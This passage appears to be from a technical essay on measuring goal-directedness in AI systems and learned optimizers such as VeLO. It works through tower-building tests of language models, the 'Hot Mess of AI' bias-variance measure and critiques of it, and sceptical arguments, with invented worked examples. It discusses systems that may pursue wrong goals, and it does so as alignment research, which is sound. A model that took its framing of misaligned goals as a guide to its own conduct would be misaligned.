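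Most models fell short of that height. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only part of the task. In a task that combined measuring, planning and building, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built its towers without doing so. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they stayed well below what its abilities allowed.

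Low performance did not always mean low goal-directedness. In another task, the models knew the heights of the blocks and had to build two towers as nearly equal as they could, while the software sometimes replaced their actions with random ones and inserted distracting text from Wikipedia. No model did this perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on goal-directedness because they built as well as they did when building was their only job. GPT-4o scored lower because it was nearly perfect at building in isolation but no better than the others at the full task. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not just the task.

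For a learned optimizer, performance could be the negative of the final loss. Suppose that the target model sorts pictures into ten classes. Before training it guesses, which gives a loss of about 2.30, and this figure can stand in for the result of random updates. The optimizer brings the loss down to 1.80. If the best loss it could have reached with the same abilities is 1.20, its score is

(2.30 − 1.80) / (2.30 − 1.20) = 0.45

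If the best loss is 0.60, the score falls to 0.29. Neither figure for the best loss comes from the run itself. It depends on what one counts as an ability:

| What the optimizer is able to do | Best attainable loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Only make the updates it made | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| Also shrink its steps when the loss rises | 1.20 | 0.45 |
| Also find better directions | 0.60 | 0.29 |

The losses are invented, but the top row describes a real problem. If a system's abilities include only what it actually does, its best possible performance is its actual performance, and it scores 1. SGD with a fixed step size can only follow its formula, so it would count as fully goal-directed, even while diverging. If it raised the loss from 2.30 to 9.00, the numerator and the denominator would both be −6.70, and the score would still be 1.

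Everitt and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring abilities separately on simpler tasks, and researchers could do the same with VeLO. They could measure how strongly VeLO shrinks its steps when the loss gets worse on a familiar task, as it did in the validation-loss experiment. They could then repeat a failing run and shrink VeLO's steps by the same amount whenever the loss rises. The final loss of the repeated run would be an estimate of what VeLO could have reached by using an ability it has shown elsewhere.

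This would be more informative than another loss curve, but it would not settle the argument. Everitt and colleagues assume that a small subtask demands less goal-directedness than a long task, so a model's performance on the subtask shows its ability. They also checked whether longer texts explained the models' worse performance on the full tasks, and found that they did not. For VeLO, the obvious rival explanation is that its loss inputs on a failing run lie outside the range in which it learned to respond. Someone who thinks VeLO pursues low loss could then say that it lacks the ability to shrink its steps on that run and give it a score of 1.00, while someone who thinks it follows a heuristic would include that ability and give it 0.45. They would still have their original disagreement, now over whether to count that ability in the score's denominator.

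### Whether the errors are consistent

Another approach is to ask whether a system fails in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, reason that a system pursuing the wrong goal should make consistent errors, while the errors of a system that pursues no stable goal should be scattered. They use a standard way of splitting the average squared error into two parts:

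error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance from the average result to the target, and variance measures how widely results scatter around their own average. If two attempts both land 3 units to the right of a target, bias² is 9 and the variance is 0. If one lands 3 units to the right and the other 3 units to the left, the bias is 0 and the variance is 9. Hägele and colleagues use the term "error-incoherence" for the share of the error that comes from variance.

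Most of their experiments use language models. The longer these models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Larger models' errors were more consistent than smaller models' on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though this last trend was noisy.

One experiment is about optimization itself. The researchers trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to imitate an optimizer that was minimizing a bowl-shaped loss in four dimensions:

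f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

Here x is the current position and b is the bottom of the bowl. The matrix A determines how sharply the bowl curves in each direction. Its condition number was 50, so the bowl curved 50 times as sharply in its steepest direction as in its shallowest. The optimizer took 4,096 steps from each of 20,000 random starting points. Every step went straight downhill and was 0.005 units long. This produced about 80 million pairs of a position and the step taken from it. The transformers, which had between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters, learned to predict the digits of the step from the digits of the position.

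In the test, each transformer started from 4,096 points and took 2,048 steps, predicting each step from the position the previous one had reached. The researchers then calculated the bias and variance of the final positions relative to the bottom of the bowl, using a distance measure that gives more weight to steep directions.

Larger transformers imitated the steps better, stayed on the optimizer's path for longer and reached a lower loss. As size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so variance made up a growing share of the remaining error. Variance's share also rose during a run for models of every size, but it levelled off sooner in the smaller models because they eventually left the path and stagnated. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learn the correct objective faster than they learn to sustain a long sequence of steps.

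The experiment does not support the strong reading that the larger transformers have the right goal but lack the ability to reach it reliably, which is how a defender of VeLO would describe VeLO. Meta-training scores a learned optimizer on the target model's loss, whereas these transformers were scored only on how well they copied each step, and they did not receive the loss as an input. A transformer that copied the steps perfectly would have almost no bias, but it would be reproducing a fixed formula. Low bias shows that a transformer has learned which way the formula moves, and hardly anyone thinks the formula has an objective of its own.

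The test conditions also differ from those in which learned optimizers fail. The bowl was the same as in training, and the test runs were only half as long as the runs the transformers had learned from. Unlike in training, where every position came from the optimizer's path, the transformers had to continue from positions their own mistakes had led to. This resembles the build-up of errors that Huang and colleagues describe in long runs, but the test provides little evidence about unfamiliar tasks.

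Consistency is also a poor sign of a goal. Return to the single weight with a curvature of 2.1, and start one run at 1 and another at −1. After ten steps, three simple rules give these results:

| Rule | Final weights | Bias² | Variance | Variance's share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with step size 0.1 | 0.09 and −0.09 | 0 | 0.009 | 100% |
| SGD with step size 1 | 2.59 and −2.59 | 0 | 6.73 | 100% |
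| Add 1 to the weight at every step | 11 and 9 | 100 | 1 | 1% |

The rule that always adds 1 does not use the loss, yet its errors are by far the most consistent. SGD gets the same share with both step sizes, although one run converges and the other diverges. The rules are deterministic, so the scatter comes entirely from the different starting points, as in the experiment with the transformers.

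The result for the diverging rule would reverse if one measured the loss instead of the weights. Both of its runs end with a loss of 7.06, so the error would be all bias and no variance. Researchers who applied this measure to VeLO would probably have to use the loss, since two neural networks with very different weights can be equally good. Because the loss cannot fall below its minimum, errors in different runs could never cancel out, so every failure would show some bias.

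### Criticism of the consistency measure

The paper drew several critical responses on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI alignment. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects to the optimizer experiment in particular. RobertM argues that the small transformers had a large bias because they could not imitate the optimizer well, which is different from aiming at something else. RobertM adds that variance could make up a high share of a nearly perfect system's error, while a rock would count as extremely coherent by the paper's measure.

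In a reply under RobertM's critique, the paper's side agreed with some of these points. They suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for the paper's measure and conceded that some of the writing overstated the results' implications for alignment. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, said that the team had revised the accompanying blog post. The revised post makes explicit that the measure covers only the relative contribution of variance to error, not the size of the error or the consistency of successful runs. These replies clarify the terminology but do not refute RobertM's distinction between two sources of bias, which is the distinction that matters for learned optimizers.

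Other critics questioned the experiments with language models. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* proposes that a long chain of reasoning can make more answers look plausible than a short one can. If so, the link between long reasoning and scattered answers might come from the questions rather than the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies. A measure applied to optimizers could likewise combine overshooting and moving uphill, which need different remedies.

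Consistency can still help answer the narrower question of whether meta-training reliably produces a particular goal. If copies of one design, like those Harrison and colleagues compared, ended up in different places when they failed, it would be hard to attribute their failures to a single wrong goal that meta-training had given them all, though each copy could still have its own goal.

### Whether anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively

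Depending on the measure, a single diverging run of SGD can look like an agent, a device, or a fully goal-directed system, and its errors can be all variance or all bias. This is consistent with the view that goal-directedness depends on the observer. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure it objectively, because a score only shows how well a system fits the model of goals and agents that the researchers chose.

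Much of their criticism concerns a measure from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024). It scores a system by how much better than chance one can predict its behaviour if one assumes that it pursues a given goal, at whatever level of skill fits best. In the paper's example, a mouse has to go left or right to reach some cheese. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. The measure therefore does not require competence. But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, so an optimizer that raised the loss at every opportunity would score as highly as one that always lowered it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a simple fix is to give a negative score to anything that does worse than chance.

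They also found that success at an easy task is weaker evidence of a goal. As they enlarged the target area in a small grid, the score of the best policy for reaching it fell, because more policies would have reached it anyway. Likewise, many rules can lower the loss on a small, familiar network, so VeLO's success there is little evidence that it is directed at low loss.

Rajcic and Søgaard raise a deeper problem about how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow or an end to its hunger. On ordinary runs, VeLO's behaviour fits "low loss", "low loss at the planned last step" and "low loss at the planned last step of a run of familiar length" about equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem makes the problem worse, because it shows that any goal can fit even a complete record of a system's behaviour, given some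 account of the system's abilities.

At least one of their objections does not apply to a learned optimizer that trains a network on a fixed dataset. They show that the mathematics becomes intractable when two mice compete for the cheese and each has to guess what the other will do, but such an optimizer has no competitor.

They also argue that looking inside the system does not help, because different systems can realize the same goal in very different ways. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify the task from a network's raw weights. The classifiers did no better than chance, but the weights may still have contained the information. Testing each network on data from both tasks would presumably have shown which one it had learned. Maheswaranathan and colleagues had more success with learned optimizers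 because they studied how the networks responded to different gradients.

The best answer to the sceptics is that measures of goal-directedness are useful in practice even if the assumptions behind them are only rules of thumb. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to this reply, as long as researchers state the assumptions prominently and use the measures only where appropriate.

A measurement can depend on a framework without being arbitrary. A car's speed depends on what it is measured against, but once that is settled, anyone can check the figure. Similarly, once researchers have specified a goal, a list of abilities and a rival heuristic, the goal-based account and the heuristic will often predict different responses to a change that nobody has tried yet. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones, since a true goal should keep predicting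 behaviour when conditions change. The permeable wall in CoinRun was an intervention of this kind, and so is outcome devaluation in rats.

Once the results are known, a sceptic can always find another combination of goal and abilities that fits them. But an account of VeLO that needs a new assumption to explain each failure predicts nothing, and an account that correctly predicted those failures would deserve more trust.

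An experiment could partly settle the dispute over whether VeLO scores 1.00 or 0.45, which depends on whether VeLO is able to shrink its steps on a failing run. A researcher could take the loss inputs from a familiar run in which VeLO did shrink its steps and feed them to VeLO during the failing run. If its steps then shrank, VeLO probably couldn't detect the failure from the original loss inputs, and the failure would be little evidence about its goal. If its steps stayed the same, unreadable loss inputs would not explain the failure, although some other unfamiliar input might still be interfering.
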